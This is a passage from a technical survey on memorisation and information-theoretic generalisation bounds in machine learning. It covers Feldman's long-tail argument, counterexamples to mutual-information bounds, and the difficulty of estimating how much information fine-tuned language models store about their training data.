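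An exact calculation needs another training run for every text. Researchers avoid this in artificial languages by using unseen strings that are about as frequent in the language as the training string, since such strings have similar losses on average. This is harder to do with ordinary text, where the frequency of a whole document means little.

Their experiments with a 7-billion-weight model also show that memorising an example is not always a fault. At the epoch when loss on new strings was lowest, nearly all the training strings in one artificial language already counted as memorised, as did a sizable share in another. Stopping at the first sign of memorisation would have given a worse model in both cases. Larger training sets reduced both contextual memorisation and the loss on new strings, but some memorisation remained even at the best epoch. Brown and colleagues proved that for certain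 tasks no accurate learner can avoid memorisation.

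## The view that stored information and overfitting come apart

Leaving out what a model learns about the source still assumes that storing less about individual examples is better. Other researchers dispute this. In some tasks, a model that memorises individual examples makes fewer mistakes on new data than one that does not. In others, the trained weights reveal almost everything about the training set, yet the generalisation gap is tiny.

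### Rare subtypes and the cost of not memorising

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 customer messages to decide whether a message deserves a refund. The messages the company receives fall into subtypes, and knowing the right answer for one subtype doesn't help with the others. A quarter of all messages belong to a few common subtypes. Half belong to 500 uncommon subtypes, each making up one message in 1,000. The last quarter is spread over 250,000 very rare subtypes, each making up one message in a million.

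In a typical training set, about 184 of the uncommon subtypes and 250 of the very rare ones appear exactly once. The table compares a model that memorises the answers for these 434 subtypes with one that guesses whenever it has seen a subtype only once.

| Model | Training error | Error on new messages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises answers seen once | 0% | 21.7% | 21.7 points |
| Guesses for subtypes seen once | 21.7% | 30.9% | 9.2 points |

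Memorising more than doubles the gap, but it lowers the error on new messages by 9.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the 184 uncommon subtypes, which account for 18.4% of new messages, while the 250 very rare ones account for 0.025%. A subtype that has appeared once looks the same whether it is uncommon or very rare, so the model can't memorise all the useful answers without also memorising the useless ones.

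Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this argument into a theorem. If labels carry no information about how common a subtype is, then averaged over possible tasks,

error on new data ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of examples seen once that the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that appeared exactly once among n examples. With α as the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype,

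τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

In the refund example, τ₁ is 0.000424. The guessing model gets 217 of the 434 messages wrong, and multiplying 217 by τ₁ gives the 9.2 points in the table. The proof fixes the training set and adds up how much each mistake raises the expected error rate. A mistake on a subtype raises it by that subtype's expected frequency, whatever the training method, so the total is lowest only when the model fits every subtype in the training set.

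Feldman also works out a case where subtype frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, meaning that the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and failing to fit these single examples raises it by about 7 percentage points. The size of this increase depends on subtypes with frequencies near 1/n. If nearly all subtypes are either much more common or much rarer than that, memorising single examples barely reduces the error.

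A compression penalty can therefore make a model less accurate. Suppose the trade-off objective from the PAC-Bayes bound has c = 2, so that β is 0.002 for the 1,000 messages, and the prior gives both answers equal probability. The Gibbs distribution then gives an answer seen once a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. The model gets 38% of new messages from the 184 uncommon subtypes wrong, which adds 7 points to its error, even though the penalty narrows the gap as the theory predicts.

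Some of the evidence comes from differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any single example can affect the model. Feldman cites models trained this way that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for models trained without it. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole difference. In a more direct follow-up, Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorised images from the training set significantly lowered accuracy on new images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

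The argument is weaker when labels are unreliable. In Feldman's theorem, fitting a single example helps less when its label is only slightly more likely to be right than the next most likely label. If many other examples of the same subtype show that a label is wrong, memorising it can do harm. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* gives a similar warning about data with many wrong labels. Pretraining may also weaken the argument, because a language model that can already handle a rare kind of question gains little from memorising the one example of it in the fine-tuning data.

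### Why an accurate model may have to store irrelevant details

A label takes only a few bits, so Feldman's result could still be compatible with a strict limit on stored information. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks that rule out such a limit, because an accurate model has to store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including random errors in them.

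One of the tasks is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each of N subtypes has a reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subtype's number, the beginning of its reference string up to a random length, and the next bit, which is the label. Each bit has probability δ of being replaced by a random bit, so on average a fraction δ/2 of the bits are wrong. The trained model has to predict the next bit from the beginning of a new string from one of the subtypes. If the subtypes are equally common and there are as many examples as subtypes, about 37% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype.

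The proof reduces the task to a game between two people. Alice has one training string and sends Bob a message, which represents the weights. Bob has the beginning of a new string from the same subtype and must predict its next bit.

1. Bob can do better than guess only if Alice's string is long enough to include the position he needs, and no coin toss has replaced the bit there in either string. In those cases, giving the right answer is the same as reporting Alice's bit.
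2. Alice does not know which position Bob will need, so her message has to let him recover the bit at any of them. If he is wrong with probability γ, Fano's inequality says that his remaining uncertainty about the bit is at most h(γ), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.
3. Adding up the positions, the message must carry at least 1 − h(γ) bits of information per bit of Alice's string.
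4. Part of this is information about the reference string, which counts as knowledge of the source. Alice's string provides at most 1 − h(δ/2) bits of it per position. Subtracting leaves h(δ/2) − h(γ) bits per position, and these concern the random errors in Alice's copy.

Let k be the expected number of examples that are the only ones of their subtype, and ε the amount by which the model's error exceeds the lowest possible. For equally common subtypes the result is

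I(W;S|Θ) ≥ k × (d+1)/2 × [h(δ/2) − h(γ)] − k log₂ N, with γ = 2εn / [k(1−δ)²]

Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorisation. With 1,000 subtypes, 1,000 examples, 1,000-bit strings and one bit in ten wrong, a model with the lowest possible error must store at least 83,000 bits of it. This minimum falls to 70,000 bits at 0.1 percentage points above the lowest error, and to about 5,500 bits at 1 point above. The theorem therefore implies a lot of memorisation only for models very close to the best possible.

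The stored errors don't help with new strings. The model keeps them because a wrong bit can't be distinguished from a right one with only one example. Someone who knew the reference strings could write down an optimal model without looking at the training data. The need to store errors also fades once the training data contains several examples of every subtype.

In the other main task, a model must identify which cluster a long list of bits belongs to, although most of the bits are random. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression and small neural networks on artificial data of this kind. They recovered on average more than 97% of the bits in the examples that were alone in their cluster, using only the models' answers to queries.

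These tasks assume that subtypes are unrelated. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for other problems with many binary features, where a model has only one relevant example to learn from.

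### Learners that store a lot and have a small gap

In the tasks above, memorisation lowers the error but widens the gap, so the information bounds still describe the gap correctly. Other results concern learners whose gap is small even though the bounds are useless.

The earliest examples involve thresholds. A threshold learner sees whole numbers between 1 and N, each labelled 0 if it is below some unknown cut and 1 if above, and has to find the cut. This is easy, because with n training examples the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, however large N is. But in *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), Bassily and colleagues prove that if a learner always outputs a threshold that fits every training example, then for some source the stored information I(W;S) is at least of order log log N. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) strengthens the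 result by removing a factor that shrank as the number of examples grew. If N has no limit, no fixed amount of stored information is enough for such a learner. The bound grows extremely slowly, though, and for numbers a million bits long, log₂ log₂ N is only about 20.

A learner that averages its training examples gives a more extreme case. Suppose each example is a vector of 3 million random signs, +1 or −1, divided by √3,000,000 so that the vector has length 1. The model outputs a vector of 3 million numbers, and its loss is the squared distance to a new example. Outputting the average of 100 training examples does almost as well as possible, with an expected generalisation gap of 0.02. But each number in the average carries about 4.4 bits about the training set, or 13 million bits in all. If σ is set from the range of the loss, 0 to 4, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap is about 850.

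Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves that other accurate learners have the same problem as averaging. For any accurate learner, there is a source of examples like these for which I(W;S) grows in proportion to the number of weights, d, when the number of examples, n, is fixed. Adding enough noise to remove this information also ruins the model. The minimum that the theorem guarantees is modest. For learners with the best general rate of improvement, the resulting bound on the gap is at least of order √d / n^(9/4). With 3 million weights and constants ignored, this falls below 1 once there are about 28 examples. The averaging learner stores far more than this minimum.

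Steinke and Zakynthinou's paired measure, I(W;U|Z̃), avoids such enormous numbers because it can never exceed n bits, but it reaches that maximum in the averaging example. The dot product of the average with a training example is about 0.01, while with an unused example it is about 0, give or take 0.00006. Anyone with the weights can therefore tell all 100 training examples from their unused partners. The paired bound is 4.7, which is more than the largest possible loss. The actual gap between training and test loss is small because the difference that identifies the training examples hardly affects the loss.

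In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) describe a problem where gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, stores more information as the training set grows, even though the generalization gap shrinks. Each example is a long list of random zeros and ones. Some positions are zero in every training example, and gradient descent moves the weights at those positions by a recognisable amount. An example that wasn't used in training almost always has a one in at least one of these positions, so it can be identified as unused. With n training examples, the gap shrinks like 1/√n, while I(W;S) grows at least like n³ and the paired measure at least like n. Adding Gaussian noise too small to affect the loss does not hide the pattern. The construction needs about 1.5n²2ⁿ weights,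 or 629 million for 20 examples.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) extended the failure of the paired measure to every accurate learner, using a problem where the number of weights is only somewhat larger than n². For convex losses in general, reaching an error within ε of the best takes about 1/ε² examples. On the paper's problem, the weights must then carry on the order of 1/ε² bits about which examples were in the training set. The paper also gives an attack that identifies a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely flagging an unused one. The failure concerns learners that use their data efficiently, because a learner with plenty of data can train on a random subset of about 1/ε² examples and ignore the rest, which can make the paired bound small again.

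| Result | Learners covered | Measures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| *Learners that Use Little Information* | Threshold learners that fit every training example | I(W;S) |
| Livni | All accurate learners | I(W;S) and its version for individual examples |
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent | I(W;S), the paired measure (also when taken from losses) and PAC-Bayes bounds |
| Attias and colleagues | All accurate learners that use their data efficiently | The paired measure and its version for individual examples |

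These worst cases show that a high reading cannot prove overfitting, but they do not show how often high readings and overfitting occur together in ordinary fine-tuning. A language model's loss is also not a convex function of its weights, so the theorems do not apply to it directly.

### Repairs to the bounds

Defenders of the information bounds have responded with a new measure that pairs each training example with an unused one. This solves the problem with thresholds and, as Attias and colleagues acknowledge, gives close to the best possible guarantees for classification when some model in the class makes no errors. However, it fails on convex problems with many weights.

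A further step is to look at the model's predictions or losses instead of its weights. Two sets of weights that make the same predictions then count as the same model. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) uses just one number for each pair, the difference Xᵢ between the losses on its two examples. For a loss between 0 and 1,

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ|Z̃))

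where Uᵢ records which example of the pair was in the training set and the information is in nats. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, measuring losses also achieves the best possible rate for classification without errors. But the 2023 paper itself concedes that almost all information bounds fail on at least one of the gradient-descent counterexamples.

In October 2026, *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) gave a stronger negative result, proving that accuracy can also force the loss differences to contain information. The theorem covers linear models with a range of smooth convex losses, trained on the smallest number of examples that allows a given accuracy, with the number of weights at least proportional to the number of examples. For every accurate learner in this setting, there is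 a source where the loss differences reveal a constant fraction of a bit per pair. The averaging example shows why, because the loss on each training example is about 0.02 lower than on its unused partner. The sign of the difference therefore reveals which of the two was used in training.

Yueksel also attributes the bound's failure to its scale. The formula multiplies the information by the full range of the loss, although the loss differences are typically tiny. In simulations with 50 to 3,000 examples, the differences carried about 0.9 bits per pair, and the bound was between 128 and 6,290 times the true gap. Replacing the range with the typical size of the differences fixes this. Similarly, in the averaging example, replacing the range with the actual spread of the loss lowers Xu and Raginsky's bound from 850 to 0.49.

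The repair also makes the information nearly redundant. In one set of simulations, the root-mean-square loss difference, which involves no information theory, was only 12% to 13% larger than the gap. Calculating any of these quantities requires the model's losses on unused examples, and anyone who has those losses can estimate the gap by subtraction.

Lossy bounds take a different route. They replace the trained model with a compressed version that has nearly the same gap, and count the information in that. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, first project the weights onto a few random directions and then blur the result with noise. The bound has the form

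gap ≤ average of √(2Δ × paired information in the compressed model / n) + distortion

where Δ is the average squared loss difference of the compressed model and the distortion is the change in the gap caused by compression. On the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, a single random direction is enough. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and the weights stay within a radius R, the bound becomes 8LR/√n, however many weights there are. With L = R = 1 and 10,000 examples that is 0.08.

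Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. They study the convex problem on which Attias and colleagues proved that accurate learners must memorise. They show that any learner for this problem has a compressed counterpart with almost the same generalisation gap, and that no attack can reliably identify a sizable share of the counterpart's training examples. The two results are compatible because the earlier theorem assumes that the weights stay within a fixed radius, and the counterpart's weights can lie far outside it. The new result also guarantees a similar gap but not a similar loss on new data, so it does not answer Feldman's argument, in which the model with the smaller gap is less accurate.

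*Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) addresses the gradient-descent counterexamples by also accounting for how much the model changes when the training data change slightly. Like the lossy bounds, it shows that information theory can describe these learners, but neither approach establishes that more bits in the weights mean more overfitting.

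### Held-out loss as the alternative

The practical advice that follows is to keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on them. This requires no prior over weights and no reference model, and its accuracy does not depend on how much the model has stored. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − p, the average over m held-out examples is within

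√(ln(2/p) / (2m))

of the expected loss on new data. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. As the refund example shows, this loss is also a better guide than the gap when choosing between models.

However, held-out examples can be scarce, and with only 50 of them the margin is 0.19, too wide to detect most overfitting. Setting data aside can also reduce accuracy when rare subtypes matter. If the company in the refund example holds back 200 of its 1,000 messages, the training data lacks some of the rare subtypes, and the model's error on new messages rises from 21.7% to 23.7%. Retraining on all the messages afterwards recovers the lost accuracy but leaves no unused data for testing the final model.

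Contamination is harder to notice. Held-out loss can be low even though the model does badly on new data if the held-out examples were in the pretraining corpus or closely resemble training examples. Using the same held-out set many times to choose settings has a similar effect, because the settings are gradually fitted to that set. Contaminated pretraining data also undermine PAC-Bayes bounds centred on the pretrained weights. Held-out examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data also don't reveal overfitting to the fine-tuning task.

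Held-out loss also doesn't measure privacy. The averaging learner would pass any held-out test, with a gap of 0.02, even though its weights identify every one of its training examples. Measuring the information in losses in bits can also miss what the weights store. Yueksel describes two learners, each suited to a different loss, whose weights carry exactly the same information about the training data. After a little noise is added to the loss differences, those of one learner carry at most 3n^(1/3) bits about which examples it trained on, while those of the other can carry at least n/8. For a million examples, these bounds are 300 and 125,000 bits. A low measurement from losses therefore doesn't guarantee privacy. The risk is greatest for the examples that Brown and colleagues show an accurate model may have to memorise, because a record that is the only one of its kind is often the most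 likely to identify a person.

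## Whether stored information can be estimated for a language model

Calculating the mutual information I(W;S) exactly requires knowing how likely each set of weights is after training on each possible data set. But someone who has fine-tuned a language model has only one data set and one set of weights, so researchers do extra training runs, make assumptions about the distributions, or measure a related quantity instead.

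### Noise and infinite readings

Suppose a program takes 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and stores their average as its only weight. The loss is the squared difference between the weight and a number. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* shows that the expected generalisation gap is exactly twice the variance divided by the number of examples, or 0.02. But I(W;S) is infinite, because the data determine every digit of the average.

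Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the weight makes the information finite. The average varies between data sets with a variance of 0.01, so

I(W;S) = ½ log₂(1 + 0.01/τ²)

| Noise τ | Stored information | Loss on new numbers | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 bits | 1.0200 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 bits | 1.0101 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 6.6 bits | 1.0100 | 0.02 |
| None | Infinite | 1.0100 | 0.02 |

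The noise raises the loss on training numbers and on new numbers by the same amount, τ², so the gap between the two losses, and hence the overfitting, stays the same. But each further tenfold cut in the noise adds 3.3 bits to the information estimate, because the weight is measured more precisely.

The paired measure I(W;U|Z̃) cannot be infinite, but it also depends on the noise. Without noise, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible training sets has exactly the stored average, so someone who has the whole pool of 200 numbers could work out all 100 coin results from the weight. With noise of 0.1, the paired measure is at most 0.5 bits, because it never exceeds I(W;S). *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) notes that in the noiseless example the bounds from paired examples do not shrink as the training set grows, although the true gap does.

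Measuring the information about one example at a time avoids the infinity. Even without noise, the average carries only ½ ln(100/99), or 0.005 nats, of information about any single number. Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive a bound on the gap from this quantity. The bound is 0.14 here, seven times the true gap.

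A computer stores each weight in a limited number of bits, so the information in a real model is finite, but a similar problem remains. If the random seed and the order of the examples are fixed, the same data always produce the same weights. If no two data sets produce the same weights, the weights identify the data set, and I(W;S) equals the entropy of the entire training set. I(W;S) would then be the same for a run with a tiny learning rate as for a run that memorised every text, as long as different data sets still produced different weights.

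One solution is to add real noise during training. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a bound for differentially private training. If replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, then

I(W;S) ≤ ½ε²n nats

For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.2, the limit is 200 nats, which bounds the gap at 0.1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, the limit is 5,000 nats and the bound on the gap is 0.5. The formula requires the strict form of differential privacy. Common methods for training neural networks privately satisfy a slightly weaker form, so they need a different formula.

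The other solution is to imagine noise around the finished weights, as Achille and colleagues do. They compare choosing the distributions to choosing units, and they care more about how the information changes with the coefficient β than about any single value. Estimates from two runs are therefore comparable only if the researcher used the same rule for the noise in both.

### One run gives one sample

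Repeating the fine-tuning on fresh data sets would show how the weights vary, but Nadjahi and colleagues point out that each sample of the weights requires a complete training run. Traditional estimators also need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows, because they in effect divide the space of possible values into small cells and count the samples in each. They often fail beyond about ten dimensions (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*). A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million dimensions.

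Neural estimators replace the cells with a second network, called a critic. To measure stored information, a researcher would show the critic matched pairs, each a data set with the weights trained on it, and mismatched pairs, in which the weights come from a different run. The more reliably the critic can tell them apart, the higher the estimate. A well-known method called MINE does this by maximising the right-hand side of the Donsker–Varadhan formula,

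E_P[F] − ln E_Q[exp(F)]

where F is the critic's score, P the distribution of matched pairs and Q that of mismatched pairs.

No method of this kind can certify a large value from a realistic number of runs. The proof comes from McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose that a method takes N samples and returns a number that, for any distribution, is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with 99% probability. Then for N of at least 50, the number it returns is, with at least 96% probability, no higher than

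2 ln N + 5 nats

The limit is 14.2 nats (about 20 bits) with 100 runs and 32.6 nats with a million runs. Certifying that fine-tuning stored more than 200 nats would take about 2 × 10⁴² runs.

The argument resembles the birthday paradox. If 500,000 values are equally likely, 100 draws contain a repeat only about 1% of the time, so seeing 100 different values is no evidence that more than 500,000 are possible. The entropy of 500,000 equally likely values is 13.1 nats, and the mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either. A method that certified much more than 13.1 nats from 100 draws would therefore be wrong whenever there were only 500,000 possible values.

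The limit applies to MINE because the second term of its formula averages an exponential. Rare mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate this average, but N samples have at least a one in four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N. After allowing for such events, the estimate can be no higher than ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues show problems with two other neural estimators. InfoNCE levels off at the logarithm of its batch size, or 7 bits for batches of 128, and SMILE overestimates when the true value is large.

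Neural estimators can still work when the two variables depend on each other in a simple way. Abdelaleem and colleagues got reliable results for synthetic data with 500 dimensions from as few as 256 samples, because a handful of hidden variables accounted for the whole dependence. They repeat each estimate on subsets of the data, extrapolate to correct the bias, and flag results that do not stabilize. The dependence in fine-tuning is probably not that simple. If each of 10,000 examples affects the weights in its own way, the dependence has thousands of dimensions. Even 256 samples would also require 256 fine-tuning runs.

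McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating two entropies. One trains a model to predict the first variable on its own, trains another to predict it from the second variable, and subtracts the second model's average codelength from the first's. Each codelength is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. In synthetic tests, though, this method did better than the lower-bound estimators. Applying it to weights would require a model that predicts weight files. Texts are easier to work with because a single run provides thousands of them, and methods that compare codelengths with a reference model rely on this.

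### Compressing the weights

An upper bound needs only one run. I(W;S) cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, and the entropy cannot exceed the average length of any code for them that was fixed before training. Nadjahi and colleagues choose d random directions in the space of weights, allow training to move the weights only along these, and round each of the d coordinates to one of L levels. Apart from rounding up to whole bits, the information is then at most

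d·H(p) + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of how often the levels occur. The middle term pays for recording the levels themselves and their frequencies. With 1,000 directions, 16 levels and H(p) = 3 bits, the total is 3,418 bits, or 2,369 nats. For 60,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most 0.14.

Nadjahi and colleagues used this method to obtain informative bounds for image classifiers with 199,210 and 656,810 weights. They also tried to estimate the mutual information directly in smaller experiments, but a nearest-neighbour estimator failed with more than two directions. With logistic regression, using fewer directions gave a smaller generalisation gap but more errors on new data.

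The bound covers everything in the compressed file, including general skills and the effects of the random seed, so it does not show how much of it is specific to individual examples. The bound also depends on training within the chosen directions. If the weights from an ordinary run were projected onto 1,000 random directions afterward, the short description would leave out most of what the run changed.

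### Gaussian and Fisher approximations

The Gaussian formulas also need just one run, because the researcher assumes the shape of the prior and posterior instead of sampling them. The main quantities are ½ ln det(I + λ²F/β), which accounts for the precision of the weights, and ½δᵀFδ, which accounts for how far they moved. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, λ the width of the prior, β the penalty per unit of information, and δ the change in the weights. For a language model, F is too large to store, and the usual approximations introduce different errors.

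A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights work together. Suppose that two weights affect the output almost entirely through their sum, so F has 100 in both diagonal positions and 99 in the other two. With λ²/β = 1, the log-determinant term is 3.0 nats. Dropping the 99s raises it to 4.6, and in general a diagonal approximation can raise this term but never lower it. For the distance term, the error can go either way:

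| Change in the two weights | ½δᵀFδ with the full matrix | With the diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 0.1 | 1.99 nats | 1 nat |
| One rises by 0.1, the other falls by 0.1 | 0.01 nats | 1 nat |

Every LoRA adapter contains weights that can offset each other like this. Making the entries of B 1% larger and those of A 1% smaller changes the product BA by only 0.01%. This adds almost nothing to an estimate that uses the full matrix, but an estimate that uses only the diagonal counts the change in every weight.

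Low-rank approximations keep some of these interactions but miss entire directions. A matrix built from 1,000 gradients has at most 1,000 directions with any curvature, so in an adapter with 3 million weights nearly every direction appears to have no effect on the output. This lowers the log-determinant on average. *Learning to Think* is an extreme case because its estimate starts from the gradient of a single sampled segment. However, the log-determinant of a low-rank approximation can be calculated exactly without building the large matrix, using only the dot products between the gradients. For 1,000 gradients, these fit in a 1,000 × 1,000 table.

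The estimate also depends on which answers are used to compute the gradients. Fisher information averages squared gradients over answers drawn from the model, but a common shortcut uses the training answers instead, because ordinary training computes those gradients anyway. For example, a model might have a single weight, the log odds of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, the Fisher information is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, while the squared gradient for the training answer is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 1%, the shortcut's estimate is 99 times too large. As a model memorises its training answers, the shortcut's estimate therefore falls much faster than the Fisher information.

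Programs that invert the matrix often add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. In the Gaussian formula, the prior has the same effect, with a damping constant of β/λ². Choosing the constant therefore sets how wide the prior is relative to the penalty on information. Making the constant 100 times smaller can add as much as 3.3 bits per direction, or 10 million bits for an adapter with 3 million weights. Achille and colleagues note that the information grows without limit as the prior widens.

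The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Before then, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and adding noise in those directions can lower it, so the trade-off between noise and loss no longer has a sensible solution. Achille and colleagues avoid this by replacing the true curvature with F, which is never negative. But they justify the replacement for networks that predict nearly all training examples correctly. Language models rarely predict every token correctly, because a text usually has several plausible continuations.

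If a researcher actually adds the noise to the weights and calculates the KL divergence exactly, its average over runs is an upper bound on the information in the noisy weights. This bound can be too high by orders of magnitude, as it was in the toy problem of Achille and colleagues. If the researcher uses the diagonal, low-rank or training-answer shortcut, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

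Even an accurate log-determinant would not measure overfitting. When Achille and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points, the log-determinant rose as the network learned a more complex boundary, with small bumps when it learned a new feature. They also trained a network twice, on data sets that differed in one example, and compared the distance between the final weights with the local curvature. The distance was small, which suggested that the network had not memorised the example. This comparison is more specific, but it needs a second training run for every example of interest.

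### Sliced mutual information

Another way to deal with high dimensions is to project long vectors onto random lines, measure the mutual information on each line and take the average. This is called sliced mutual information. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, used a version of it that gives each training example its own score. The score is the average over random directions θ of

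ln [p(θᵀx, y) / (p(θᵀx) p(y))]

where y is the example's label and x is its activation vector, the numbers that a layer of the model computes at the last token. The score is positive if the label is typical for such activations, and zero or negative if it is not. A model is more likely to memorise examples of the second kind, because general patterns don't explain their labels. A low score is therefore the warning sign, whereas with stored information the worry is a high reading.

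Dentan and colleagues fine-tuned LoRA adapters for three models with 7 billion weights on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They paused each run once the median training loss had fallen by 95%, scored the examples, and then let the run finish. They identified which examples the final model had memorised using a strong membership inference test that required training 100 extra models. For Gemma on the MMLU question set, the score ranked a memorised example as riskier than a non-memorised one 77.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary loss measured at the same moment.

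A practical advantage of the sliced score over the loss is that a cut-off of zero works reasonably well without tuning. Averaged over five combinations of model and data, it caught 65.8% of the memorised examples and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. However, memorised examples can be rare. They made up 2.8% of the total for Llama 2 on MMLU, and at the average rates only about one in 13 flagged examples would then be memorised. The method takes about as much computation as two-thirds of an epoch, compared with 100 epochs for the test with extra models.

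This predicts memorisation but does not estimate I(W;S). The formula uses activations and labels, so the weights and the rest of the text affect it only through the activations. Slicing the weights and the training data themselves would cause a more serious problem, which *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) analyses. The paper considers two vectors of d normally distributed numbers, where each number in one vector has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other. Their mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), which grows with d and increases without bound as ρ approaches 1. The sliced version never exceeds 3/(d − 1) nats, or 0.0007 nats for 4,096 dimensions, even when one vector completely determines the other. This limit applies when both vectors are sliced, so it does not apply directly to the method of Dentan and colleagues, which does not slice the label.

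Slicing can also rank two cases in the wrong order. With ten dimensions and ρ = 0.9, the mutual information is 8.3 nats and the sliced version is below 0.33. Replacing each vector with ten copies of its first number cuts the mutual information by nine tenths, to 0.83 nats, but raises the sliced version to 0.83. Semenenko and colleagues conclude that slicing favours repetition over content. Merely processing the weights after training can also raise the sliced version, but not ordinary mutual information.

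### A lower bound from membership guesses

A researcher who controls the training data can get a lower bound on stored information from a single run. The researcher carries out the set-up behind the paired measure, tossing a coin for each of n pairs of examples. After training, someone with the weights and all the pairs guesses the result of each toss, for instance by choosing the example with the lower loss. Let a be the probability that a guess is correct, averaged over pairs.

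1. The coin tosses are independent of one another and of the examples, so the weights carry at least as much information about the whole list of tosses as the sum of what they carry about each one.
2. The guess is calculated from the weights and the examples, so it cannot contain more information about a toss than they do.
3. If a guess is right with probability a, the remaining uncertainty about the toss is at most h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. Before the guess, the uncertainty was 1 bit.
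4. If accuracy varies between pairs, using the average accuracy can only make the bound lower, because h is a concave function.

Together these give

I(W;U|Z̃) ≥ n[1 − h(a)] bits

An accuracy of 60% implies at least 0.03 bits per pair, 75% implies at least 0.19 and 90% implies at least 0.53. With 1,000 pairs and 90% accuracy, the weights therefore hold at least 531 bits about which examples were in the training set, so I(W;S) is at least 531 bits. All of these bits are example-specific, because general knowledge of the source cannot help predict the toss.

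McAllester and Stratos's limit does not apply here, because it concerns methods that must work for every distribution, whereas the researcher tosses the coins and knows that each has exactly 1 bit of entropy. One run also provides n guesses instead of one sample. However, a is an average over repeated runs, so using the accuracy from a single run assumes that other runs with the same settings would behave similarly.

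Using only the average accuracy can discard much of the evidence. Suppose the guesser is certain and correct for 20% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest. The accuracy is then 60%, which gives 0.03 bits per pair. If the guesser also reports which guesses are certain, the researcher can apply the bound to the two groups separately and get 0.2 bits per pair.

The coin tosses must come before training, and both texts in each pair must come from the same source, but these conditions are easy to violate. If the training texts are from 2024 and the held-out ones from 2025, someone could guess correctly from the dates without looking at the weights. Running the same guessing procedure on a model that trained on neither set would reveal this problem, because the accuracy should be about 50% if the conditions are met.

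The bound can also be far below the amount stored. Each pair adds at most 1 bit, even if the model can recite a whole page from the training set. A poor guessing method also gives a low bound for a model that has stored a lot. In the averaging example with 3 million random signs, perfect guesses on 100 pairs would give a bound of only 100 bits, although the weights carry about 13 million.

### Rank measures and the noise baseline

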